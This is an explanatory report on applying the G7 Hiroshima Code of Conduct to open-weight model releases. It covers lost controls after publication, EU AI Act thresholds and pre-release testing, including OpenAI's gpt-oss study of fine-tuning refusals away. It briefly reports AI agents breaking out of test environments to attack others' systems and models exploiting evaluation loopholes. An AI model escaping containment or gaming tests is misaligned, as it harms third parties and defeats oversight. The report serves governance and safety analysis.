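# How the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct applies to developers who release open weights

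## The G7 code and what changes when model weights are public

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven voluntary actions for the companies, universities and public bodies that build the most capable AI models. The G7 is a forum of seven industrial democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) in which the European Union also takes part. Its leaders welcomed the code on 30 October 2023. The actions include testing a model before release, reporting on it, watching for misuse after release and protecting personal data.

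Many developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it, while others publish it as a file that anyone can download, run and alter. The code does not address open-source or open-weight release, so the same eleven actions apply to both kinds of developer. Several of those actions suit a company that runs its own service much better than one that gives its model away.

### How the code came about

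*Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (2025), by Teramura and Iida of Japan's communications ministry, begins with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and of GPT-4 in March 2023. G7 digital ministers discussed generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request) at a meeting in Takasaki in April 2023. At the Hiroshima summit of 19 to 21 May, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group called the "Hiroshima AI process". It would cooperate with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy and research body of mostly wealthy states, and with the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. The leaders asked for discussions by the end of the year and suggested topics such as governance, copyright, transparency and disinformation, but did not yet mention a code of conduct.

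In their statement of 7 September 2023, the G7 ministers committed to writing a code and sketched ten principles that it might include. One was that developers should "endeavor to" identify and mitigate vulnerabilities after deployment. In the October text, the drafters dropped "endeavor to" and added "incidents and patterns of misuse" to the vulnerabilities. They also extended the first principle, which had covered measures "prior to deployment", to cover deployment as well, and added an eleventh item on data quality, personal data and intellectual property. In under two months, the drafters had expanded what they ask of developers after release, and these requests are the hardest to meet for a model in other people's hands.

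In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), issued on 30 October, the leaders welcomed the code and a matching set of guiding principles, called on developers to commit to the code, and gave ministers until the end of the year to complete a wider framework. The resulting Comprehensive Policy Framework, in the G7 ministers' statement of 1 December 2023, has four parts: an OECD report on generative AI, the guiding principles, the code, and joint projects on matters such as labelling AI-generated content. The ministers extended the principles to everyone who builds, deploys or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth, on digital literacy and cooperation over emerging risks, which has no counterpart in the code. In a single sentence on openness, they also said that users of "open-sourced advanced AI" are "not exempt" from the relevant principles. Neither the code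 nor the two earlier statements contain a similar sentence, and this one applies to people who use such a model, not to the developer who published it.

### What kind of text it is

The G7 offers the code as "voluntary guidance", with no regulator and no sanctions for developers who ignore it. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) places the code among a wave of AI guidelines, many of which it classes as "soft law". Following such guidelines may help a company manage its risks, but is not guaranteed to. The drafters asked organisations to follow the code while governments develop more lasting rules, and they left each jurisdiction free to implement the actions in its own way. The code does not displace any binding law.

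The code is flexible in two ways. Developers should follow its actions in line with a "risk-based approach", matching their effort to the danger, and phrases such as "where appropriate" and "as applicable" recur throughout. The code also has no threshold of computing power or measured ability for an "advanced" system, only a statement that the term includes the most advanced foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) and generative AI systems.

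The code is also a "living document", which the G7 promised to review and update as necessary. So far governments have done more to spread it than to revise it. Japan launched a Friends Group of supporting governments in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa, and it had 56 members a year later, according to Teramura and Iida. Since February 2025 the OECD has also run a reporting framework, a questionnaire on how developers apply the code, and it launched a second version in May 2026 (OECD, 2026). The G7 digital ministers met in Paris the day after that launch, commended the new questionnaire and announced no change to the code. In February 2026 the official website of the process still carried the 2023 wording, including the promise of review (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Documents of Achievement*).

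### The eleven actions

| Action | What the G7 asks of developers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Find, assess and reduce risks throughout development, before deployment and during it |
| 2 | After deployment, find and reduce vulnerabilities and, where appropriate, incidents and misuse |
| 3 | Publish what a system can and cannot do, and which uses suit it |
| 4 | Share safety information and incident reports with industry, governments, civil society and academia |
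| 5 | Write, apply and disclose policies on governance, risk and privacy |
| 6 | Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and defences against insiders |
| 7 | Where technically feasible, help users to recognise AI-generated content, for instance by watermarks |
| 8 | Give priority to research and investment that reduce societal, safety and security risks |
| 9 | Give priority to AI that addresses great challenges such as climate, health and education |
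| 10 | Help to develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them |
| 11 | Manage the quality of input data, and protect personal data and intellectual property |

Actions 8, 9 and 10 concern a developer's research budget, choice of projects and work on standards, and they apply in the same way whether or not it publishes its model weights. The actions that deal with a system already in use, above all Action 2, are harder to apply when the weights are public.

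### Weights, and degrees of openness

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful output. Anyone who has them, along with some code and a powerful enough computer, can run the model and alter it. A small model runs on a laptop, while the largest need racks of specialised chips, which people can rent.

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private and offers the model only through its own or a partner's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever the licence and even if the developer does not publish the data and code behind it.

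Most people who download a model change it. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, costs a small fraction of the original training and can change the model a lot. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical Japanese, and someone else might fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The published original is called the base model, and each altered version is a derivative. People can also modify derivatives to make new ones, and no one who makes a derivative has to tell the original developer.

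In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers approved a non-binding vocabulary that sorts open AI into four tiers. They developed it over three months with the Open Source Initiative (2026), a non-profit that promotes open-source software. "Open Source AI with Open Data" comes with the weights, the code to run the model, the training code and the full training data, free of charge and under an open-source licence, meaning one that permits use, inspection, modification and redistribution without restrictions. "Open Source AI" is the same, except that the developer may provide a detailed description in place of data that it cannot legally or technically share. "Open Weights AI" comes with the weights and the code to run them, still under an open-source licence. "Weights Available AI" comes with the same files under a licence that restricts use, for example by allowing only research, barring commercial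 use or excluding certain countries. The ministers' "Open Weights AI" is therefore narrower than the ordinary term "open-weight model", which covers all four tiers.

The tiers differ greatly for researchers. With the data and the training code, a researcher can try to reproduce the model and trace a flaw to its source, but with the weights alone she can only probe the finished model. The tiers hardly differ for someone who wants to misuse the model, because all four include the weights and the code to run them. A research-only licence may give the developer a legal claim against a person who breaks it, if the developer can find that person, but it does not technically prevent anyone from running the model. A developer who vets each applicant before sending the weights still controls who has the model, at least until a recipient passes a copy on.

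### What a developer gives up by publishing

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer or its partner runs. This gives the developer controls that it does not have over copies of a published model that other people run.

The most obvious change is in access. The operator of a service can require an account, refuse particular customers or countries, and limit risky capabilities to people it has vetted. Once the weights are public, the developer no longer decides who uses the model. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face may ask people to give a name and accept the licence before they download the weights, but anyone who has the file can pass it on.

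The operator of a hosted model can also monitor how people use it. From its logs, it can learn that one account has sent hundreds of similar questions about power station control systems, or that a new way to get around the model's refusals is spreading. The publisher of an open-weight model has only a download count and whatever people choose to report.

The developer of a closed model can add filters, which are separate programs that check each request before the model receives it and each answer before the user does. A developer can also publish a filter alongside open weights, but whoever runs the copy decides whether to switch it on. Refusals trained into the model are part of the weights, so open release relies on them most, although fine-tuning can remove them.

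Flaws are also harder to fix once weights are public. When the operator of a service finds a flaw, it changes the model or the filters once, and every user gets the corrected version from the next request on. A developer that has published its weights can only release a new version and ask people to switch. Old copies still work, and models derived from them keep the flaw until their makers fix it.

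Finally, a developer that keeps its weights private can withdraw a model altogether, as happened in June 2026. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, reported that the American company Anthropic had taken down its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the US government, citing an unspecified national security concern, barred non-Americans from using them. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order could have stopped new downloads from its own site, but it would not have affected copies already on other people's machines.

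The episode shows why some customers see the power to withdraw as a defect. At the same summit, the French president argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, according to *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, a Reuters report in Japan Today. Chan reported that the Canadian prime minister spoke of a need for "unhindered access to AI". The G7 ministers who wrote the 2026 vocabulary likewise counted "strategic digital autonomy" among the benefits of openness, but added that governments should weigh openness against dual-use concerns, security vulnerabilities and supply-chain risks. A buyer who wants a model that no foreign government can switch off is also asking for one that its developer cannot switch off.

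Publishing a model's weights mostly shifts these controls to whoever hosts the model. A company that downloads the model and offers it to customers through its own service can check accounts, keep logs, install filters, and update or shut down that service. The original developer can do the same for its own services. But no operator can apply these controls to someone who runs a copy on a private machine.

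### The same request, sent to a service and to a copy

Suppose a man wants ransomware to use against a hospital, and he first asks a hosted service for it. An input filter may block the request, the model may refuse it, or an output filter may catch the program before he receives it. Any of these can fail, and a determined person will reword the request and try again. But his attempts leave a record, so the developer can close his account, adjust the filters for everyone and warn other developers.

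He then downloads an open-weight model and gives his own copy the same request. No filter screens it unless he has installed one. The model may well refuse, since the weights retain its training. So he fine-tunes the refusals away, or finds a derivative whose maker has already done so, and asks again. The developer sees none of this, and if it hears about the attack months later and publishes a safer version, he has no reason to download it.

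The code seems to have been written with hosted services in mind. Under Action 2, organisations should use AI systems "as intended" and "monitor for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse after deployment", which is what a company does when it operates the system it built. Under Action 7, they should try to provide tools that let users tell whether particular content came from "their advanced AI system". This is feasible when every output passes through the developer's own service, where the developer can add a watermark, but much harder when anyone can run the model without the watermarking code. Action 6 also fits a hosted service, since it calls on organisations to guard the weights.

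The qualifying phrases let a developer argue that monitoring private copies is impossible and therefore not "appropriate", which is a fair reading of Action 2 alone. That argument is a weaker defence of the release as a whole. Under Action 1, developers should reduce risks before deployment, in proportion to those risks, and a developer knows before it publishes the weights that it will lose the later controls.

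## Whether the code allows an open release, and who answers for it

Before testing its model, a developer who wants to publish weights has to settle whether the code covers the model and whether it allows open release. Neither question has a direct answer in the text. On the best reading, a developer may publish unless its own assessment shows that openly releasing that particular model would create a substantial risk.

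### Which models the code covers

The G7 set no numerical threshold for "the most advanced AI systems", although an existing limit was available. In July 2023, seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the US government, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Where those commitments mention particular models, they cover only generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

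Parts of the code follow the American text almost word for word, so the drafters probably knew of this limit and chose not to copy it. The limit would have excluded most open-weight models, because they usually trail the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, cites a 2024 estimate that the lag was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. "Most advanced" therefore seems to mean a leading group of models, and each developer has to judge whether its model belongs to that group.

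The first case is a company that publishes a general-purpose model with several hundred billion weights, close to the best closed models at coding and science. On any sensible reading, the code covers this model, even if it is a few months behind the leader. The G7 wants effort "commensurate to the risks", so the company should also do the most under each action.

A seven-billion-weight model that a Japanese university group trains from scratch, mostly on Japanese text, is not among the most advanced in any ordinary sense. The group can still endorse the code, since the G7 expressly invites academic bodies to do so, and a proportionate effort to follow it would be modest. Size is only a rough guide to danger, though. Some foundation models learn from biological sequences instead of text, and a small one of that kind could help a weapons maker more than a much larger chatbot. The group should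 check what its model can do before treating its small size as a sign of low risk.

The hardest case is a Tokyo software company that downloads a foreign open-weight model of near-frontier ability and fine-tunes it on medical Japanese. The fine-tuned model keeps most of the original's abilities, so it is about as advanced. It is debatable whether the company is "developing" the model, because it did only a tiny fraction of the training. But the G7 wants organisations to apply the actions at every stage from design to use, and Action 11 lists fine-tuning among the measures a developer may take to stop a system leaking confidential data. So it is more natural to treat the company as a developer of what it changed.

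The base model's country of origin makes no difference to this. It may matter in practice, though, because a foreign developer that never endorsed the code may have published few test results for the Tokyo company to rely on. The company also cannot assume that the original safeguards survived its own changes to the model. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change.

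No outside body checks these judgments. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff verify that a reporting organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They do not assess the substance of the report, and a listing does not certify compliance with the code.

### What Action 6 protects

Action 6 is the only action that mentions model weights, and on a quick reading it could seem to ban open release. Under it, developers should store and work with the weights of advanced systems in a secure environment "with limited access", whereas a public download link gives anyone access.

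Action 6 can be read in two ways. On the anti-theft reading, it covers theft by hackers, spies and disloyal employees, and a developer may still choose to publish its weights. On the keep-private reading, the G7 expects the weights of advanced systems to stay private, so a developer who publishes them should explain why.

The wording of the code offers one good argument for reading it as requiring developers to keep weights private. In the American commitments, the passage on secure storage concerns "unreleased" weights. The G7's version is very similar, but its sentence on storage covers "the model weights of advanced AI systems" without that qualification. The drafters may have meant to widen the scope. Action 6 also applies "across the AI lifecycle", which includes the period after release.

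The anti-theft reading is still the better one, mainly because the G7 explained in the same sentence that limited access is meant to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release" and "unauthorized access". A release approved by the developer's management is sanctioned, and anyone who downloads a file the developer offers to everyone is authorised to do so. In the next paragraph, on insider threats, the drafters gave the example of limiting access to "proprietary and unreleased model weights". They would hardly have needed the word "unreleased" if they expected developers never to release weights.

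The American background also favours it. Meta was among the seven companies that signed in July 2023. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from the research centre GovAI, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that Meta was already letting people download and modify some of its most advanced models, and that the announcement had no details on how a company should decide on an intentional release. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) put the idea more fully, saying that companies should release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". The G7 did not carry this condition on deliberate release over into Action 6. Its drafters may have understood the borrowed words differently from the Americans, but nothing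 in the code suggests that they did.

Action 6 still matters to an open-weight developer. Its weights are unreleased until publication, so an employee who posts them before the safety tests finish causes the unsanctioned release that the G7 had in mind, even if the company planned to publish a month later. Many developers also keep versions they never mean to publish, such as one without trained refusals for internal testing. After publication, the developer should protect the account from which it distributes the model, because an intruder could replace the official file with an altered one. Digital signatures on the files would let users detect the swap.

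### The clause against substantial risks

The closest thing to a ground for not releasing a model is in the code's introduction, before the numbered actions. There the G7 lists ways of developing or deploying advanced AI that are "not acceptable". They include helping terrorists or criminals, weakening democracy and doing particular harm to some person or group. The last and broadest item is any way that would "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights".

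A developer cannot easily avoid the clause by arguing that it merely published a file and that other people deploy it, because the clause covers development as well as deployment. Offering a finished model to the public for use is also deployment in any ordinary sense, although the G7 does not define the word.

The words "in ways that" are the most useful for the release decision. They limit the G7's objection to certain ways of developing or deploying a system, so the same model can be acceptable as a hosted service and unacceptable as a download. Suppose tests show that a model gives real help with making a pathogen once someone has removed its refusals. The developer can reduce that risk in a hosted service with filters and account bans, but not in copies people have downloaded. The substantial risk then comes from releasing the weights, so the clause gives the developer a reason to keep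 them private while still selling access.

But the G7 does not explain how large a risk must be to count as substantial under this clause. It also sets no baseline, so a developer cannot tell whether to count all the harm people could do with its model or only the marginal risk, meaning the harm beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Action 1 uses a different standard, under which testing and mitigation should ensure that systems do not pose "unreasonable" risks. Calling a risk unreasonable normally implies weighing it against the benefits, whereas "substantial" describes only its size. A developer that expects great benefits from openness will prefer the standard in Action 1.

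Each developer decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* also criticizes the fact that developers decide on open release by their own judgment alone, without shared standards. The code has not changed this. It does assume that developers make a decision, because Action 3 says they should publish the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) done to judge a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". A developer that takes this seriously would write down, before testing begins, which results would stop it from releasing the model.

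### Who answers for what

Several actors handle an open-weight model, but the G7 addressed the code only to developers. Its ministers extended the principles to other actors in the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*. They recognised that actors have "different responsibilities" and that only developers can apply some elements of the eleven principles, but did not specify which elements or who should take over the rest.

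The most detailed attempt to divide the work comes from outside the G7. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, published by the non-profit Partnership on AI, grew out of a workshop the group held with the software platform GitHub in April 2024. It distinguishes model providers, model adapters (who make derivatives), hosting services and application developers, and names the main actors for each of 15 safety measures. To limit sexual imagery of real people made without their consent, for example, the model provider can screen such material out of the training data, and both the provider and the adapter can add content filters. The hosting service can enforce its rules against models built to produce it, and the application developer can add detection and a way for users to report abuse.

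Applying the same division to the code gives roughly the following. The allocation is an interpretation, because the G7 published none.

| Party | What it can reasonably answer for | Where the code is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Testing before release (Action 1), public documentation (Action 3), security until publication (Action 6), training data (Action 11) | Whether it answers for derivatives, and for how long it should keep issuing fixes |
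| Maker of a derivative | Tests and documentation for what it changed, and the data it added | How much change turns a user into a developer |
| Hosting platform | Its rules on which models it carries, and the removal of models that break them | Everything specific to platforms, which none of the eleven actions mentions |
| Deployer | Monitoring its own service, responding to incidents, labelling output | Whether it must tell the base developer about flaws it finds |

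The code mentions deployers once, in Action 3, as readers of the developer's documentation. It does not mention hosting platforms, although they are the only party in the chain that can stop distribution of a dangerous derivative to many people at once. Some platforms only store files, while others also run the models for their users. The Partnership on AI points out that platforms that run models can monitor use much as an application developer does. These platforms should count as deployers of the models they run.

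Suppose the Tokyo company's model in the medical example recommends a dangerous dose to a doctor whose hospital has installed it. If the base model already had this fault and its developer knew, the developer should have disclosed it under Action 3. If the fault came from the company's own training data, the company should have caught it in testing. The hospital should stop using the model and report the error. But it may be impossible to tell which happened without the base developer's training records, and the G7 does not ask base developers to open those records to the makers of derivatives. It encourages all parties to share information "as appropriate", so the Tokyo company depends on the base developer's goodwill.

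The code does not make anyone legally accountable. The only formal consequence is that the OECD may remove an organisation from its list if the organisation's conduct does not match the report it filed. This does not affect a platform or a maker of derivative models that never filed a report.

### The EU's exemption and its limit

Binding law may also apply to the same release. For a Japanese developer, the most important is the European Union's AI Act, which covers providers outside the EU who place models on its market. Japan's own AI law carries no fines. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises the current EU rules. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the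 rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and medical devices.

Unlike the G7, the European Commission sets a numerical threshold. Under its guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. By a common rule of thumb, training a text model takes about six operations per weight for each token (word fragment) in its training data. By that estimate, the university group's model, with seven billion weights and two trillion training tokens, used about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, just below the threshold. With 13 billion weights and the same data, it would have used about 1.6 × 10^23 and exceeded it. A model can therefore come under the AI Act while being far from "most advanced" in the G7's sense.

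Articles 53 and 54 of the EU AI Act exempt some open-source developers from keeping technical documentation and appointing a representative in the EU. These developers still need a copyright policy and a training summary. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists the conditions for the exemption: a free and open-source licence, no monetisation, and public access to the model's architecture, weights and usage information. A research-only or non-commercial licence does not meet the first condition, so a developer who releases what the G7 ministers call "Weights Available AI" gets no exemption.

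The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Article 51 presumes such risk when training has used more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. Training a model of 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well over the threshold. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the developer of such a model must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure the model's safety and security, even if the model is open-source. The company in the first of the three cases would therefore lose the exemption at about the point where the G7's code applies to it most fully.

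CADE also reports that someone who modifies a model may become a provider in their own right, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-weight model, a third is about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. One fine-tuning pass over 100 million tokens of medical Japanese takes about 2.4 × 10^20, or one part in 150,000 of the original training compute. Neither the Tokyo company nor a hobbyist who trains away the model's refusals would come close to the threshold. Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters for safety, so the G7's vaguer standard of proportion to risk is the better guide on this point.

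The EU also has its own voluntary code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which helps developers comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues report that its drafters acknowledged how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release, and encouraged developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. The Hiroshima code has no equivalent passage.

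### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the general-purpose rules since 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, had found the office very cooperative before that date.

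The best-known cases so far concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon in November that the office had asked the largest companies about outside testing and monitoring after release, and had since sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. She said that requests for information always come first, but that investigations could follow. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

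These cases concern events in the companies' own tests, not published weights. An open-weight developer would find Virkkunen's question about monitoring much harder to answer than OpenAI or Anthropic would, and the Commission has not yet indicated publicly what answer it would accept.

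## Testing a model before its weights are published

An open-weight developer has to find the serious problems before publication, and Action 1 covers this work. The G7 names seven kinds of risk that deserve attention "as appropriate". The table lists them, with a question about each for developers planning an open release.

| Risk named in Action 1 | What an open-weight developer should find out |
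|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Whether the model, once it no longer refuses, gives real help to someone without specialist training |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Whether it can find and exploit software flaws, and how far the same ability helps defenders |
| Health and safety, including tool use and control of physical systems | What it can do when a user connects it to other software or to machines |
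| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Whether it can set itself up on a new computer, given that its files are already public |
| Bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law | How it treats different groups in the languages people will use |
| Disinformation and other threats to democratic values and human rights | How convincing and how cheap its output is when no provider is watching for campaigns |
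| Chain reactions that could affect a whole city, sector or community | How many products could inherit the same flaw from it |

Developers should run their own tests for these risks and bring in independent testers. The code calls for a combination of methods but names only red-teaming. Testing should take place in secure environments and at several checkpoints, and developers should keep records that let them trace the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system. The code sets no pass mark beyond the aim that systems should not pose "unreasonable" risks.

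The useful stages for checking an open-weight model come early. Before training, the developer can still change the data. After the main training run but before refusal training, testers can see what the model does when it doesn't refuse. The release candidate needs the fullest tests, because later corrections won't reach every copy.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends new tests after any material change to a model's training data, training methods, architecture, tools or mode of release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues work at Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models. Under this recommendation, a company that has offered a model only through its own service would need to test it again when it decides to publish the weights.

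A secure environment matters more than usual when a developer tests a model before publishing its weights, because the developer has to make a dangerous version to learn how dangerous others could make the model.

### Which versions to test

A company that runs a hosted service can test the product its customers will use, including its filters and refusals. People who download an open-weight model may run it without the filters, without the refusals, or with tools the developer never supplied, so the developer should test it in each of these conditions.

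Developers can easily test a model without its filters. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filters are trivial for users to disable. A low rate of harmful answers reported by a developer for the model and its filter together is therefore weak evidence about the model people will download.

Testing after fine-tuning takes more work. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Most users could not do this themselves, but Tse and colleagues, who distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like the original developer's, point out that one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. So a developer should judge its model by what the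 most capable plausible attacker could get it to do, even if it expects few such attackers.

The developer can also measure how much of a base model's safety training users would accidentally undo by fine-tuning it. It can fine-tune copies on typical material, such as customer-service conversations or Japanese medical texts, and then repeat its safety tests.

Tools matter because a model can use information that it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data with text related to biological threats removed. The models knew little about the subject but could still use such information when the researchers supplied it with the question, as a search tool would. A developer who tests only what a model learned in training will miss this ability.

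Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower measured ability than a hosted one, because modified versions are bound to appear. They don't say how much lower and instead recommend an overall judgment, which leaves the developer a lot of discretion. They also warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a reassuring result may be wrong.

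### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two text-only open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and it has published a detailed account of tests on modified versions. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the developers of other recent open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. The OpenAI researchers wanted to know what the larger gpt-oss model could do for someone who had trained the refusals away.

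OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's best internal training methods. They made a copy of the model that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They also trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser, and in hacking, with a browser and a command line. OpenAI did not release any of these copies. The researchers left out AI self-improvement because they thought the model was nowhere near dangerous in that area.

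OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss-120b to what OpenAI's internal rules call "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. The table below compares the main results with human scores. It draws on Wallace and colleagues and on OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

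| Test | Human mark | gpt-oss-120b after OpenAI's further training |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above the experts |
| 350 virology laboratory problems | 40% (average) | Above the mark |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two marks |
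| Errors in 108 published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert) | Below the mark |
| Errors in 52 unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below the mark |
| Five simulated attacks on computer networks | None, but the researchers expected a professional to complete all five | 0% without hints |

The released model scored 0% on questions about biological threats that required long answers, because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained it not to refuse and improved its performance in biology, the model scored higher than the experts. If OpenAI had tested only the released version, it would have reported that the model lacked this ability.

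The researchers also compared their modified copies with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. In biology, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on hands-on knowledge and lower on the other internal tests. In hacking, the extra training helped little. The modified copy scored three points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy tool use. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. A well-funded attacker might manage that while searching public code for flaws, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

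OpenAI also asked outsiders to review its method. The AI evaluator METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the academic Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. For example, it added a laboratory test with questions that had never been online. SecureBio also ran its own biology tests and found that the modified model performed about as well as o3. This is a reasonable version of the "independent external testing" in Action 1, but OpenAI chose the reviewers, and its own Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model fell short of High.

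On the second question, OpenAI decided that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, partly because other companies released competing models while it was still testing. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1, and SecureBio found the modified gpt-oss generally better than an unmodified R1. Then the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which were competitive with the modified gpt-oss. A few weeks earlier, the same results would have made a weaker case for releasing gpt-oss.

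Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. They did not put the rival models through the same training, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This gave gpt-oss the advantage in every comparison, which makes their finding about marginal risk more cautious. But their estimate of its absolute ability may be too low, because they used fairly small specialised datasets and simple tools, and did not try adding back the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

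The method is worth copying, but the results are of little use for judging a model released now, because the closed model used for comparison, o3, dates from April 2025. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the British government's AI Security Institute had seen since it began testing in 2023.

### Choosing what to compare the model with

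OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk. The idea is sensible, since a model that only provides what anyone can get elsewhere adds little danger. But the answer depends heavily on which models are used for comparison, and in 2026 the two obvious choices, closed models and other open models, are some months apart in capability.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks and the 7-month figure from longer simulated attacks, of which the institute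 has only a few. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model for hacking, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind.

These estimates can support opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on what it is compared with. According to the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out in June 2026, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Its release therefore added no hacking capability beyond what closed models already had, but it raised the level of capability that people could download and run without supervision.

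The second comparison is more relevant to misuse, because an attacker who runs his own copy avoids a hosted service's filters and account bans. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and it describes the months between a closed model and its open equivalent as time for defenders to prepare. A developer who treats the two kinds of access as equal ignores that preparation time.

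Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive evaluation and outside audits for open models that exceed the closed frontier, standardised tests for those that match it, and lighter measures for those well below it. This is practical, but the best open model could be well below the closed frontier and still give attackers abilities they have never had without supervision. It would be safer to apply the strictest tests to any model that might lead the open field in a dangerous ability.

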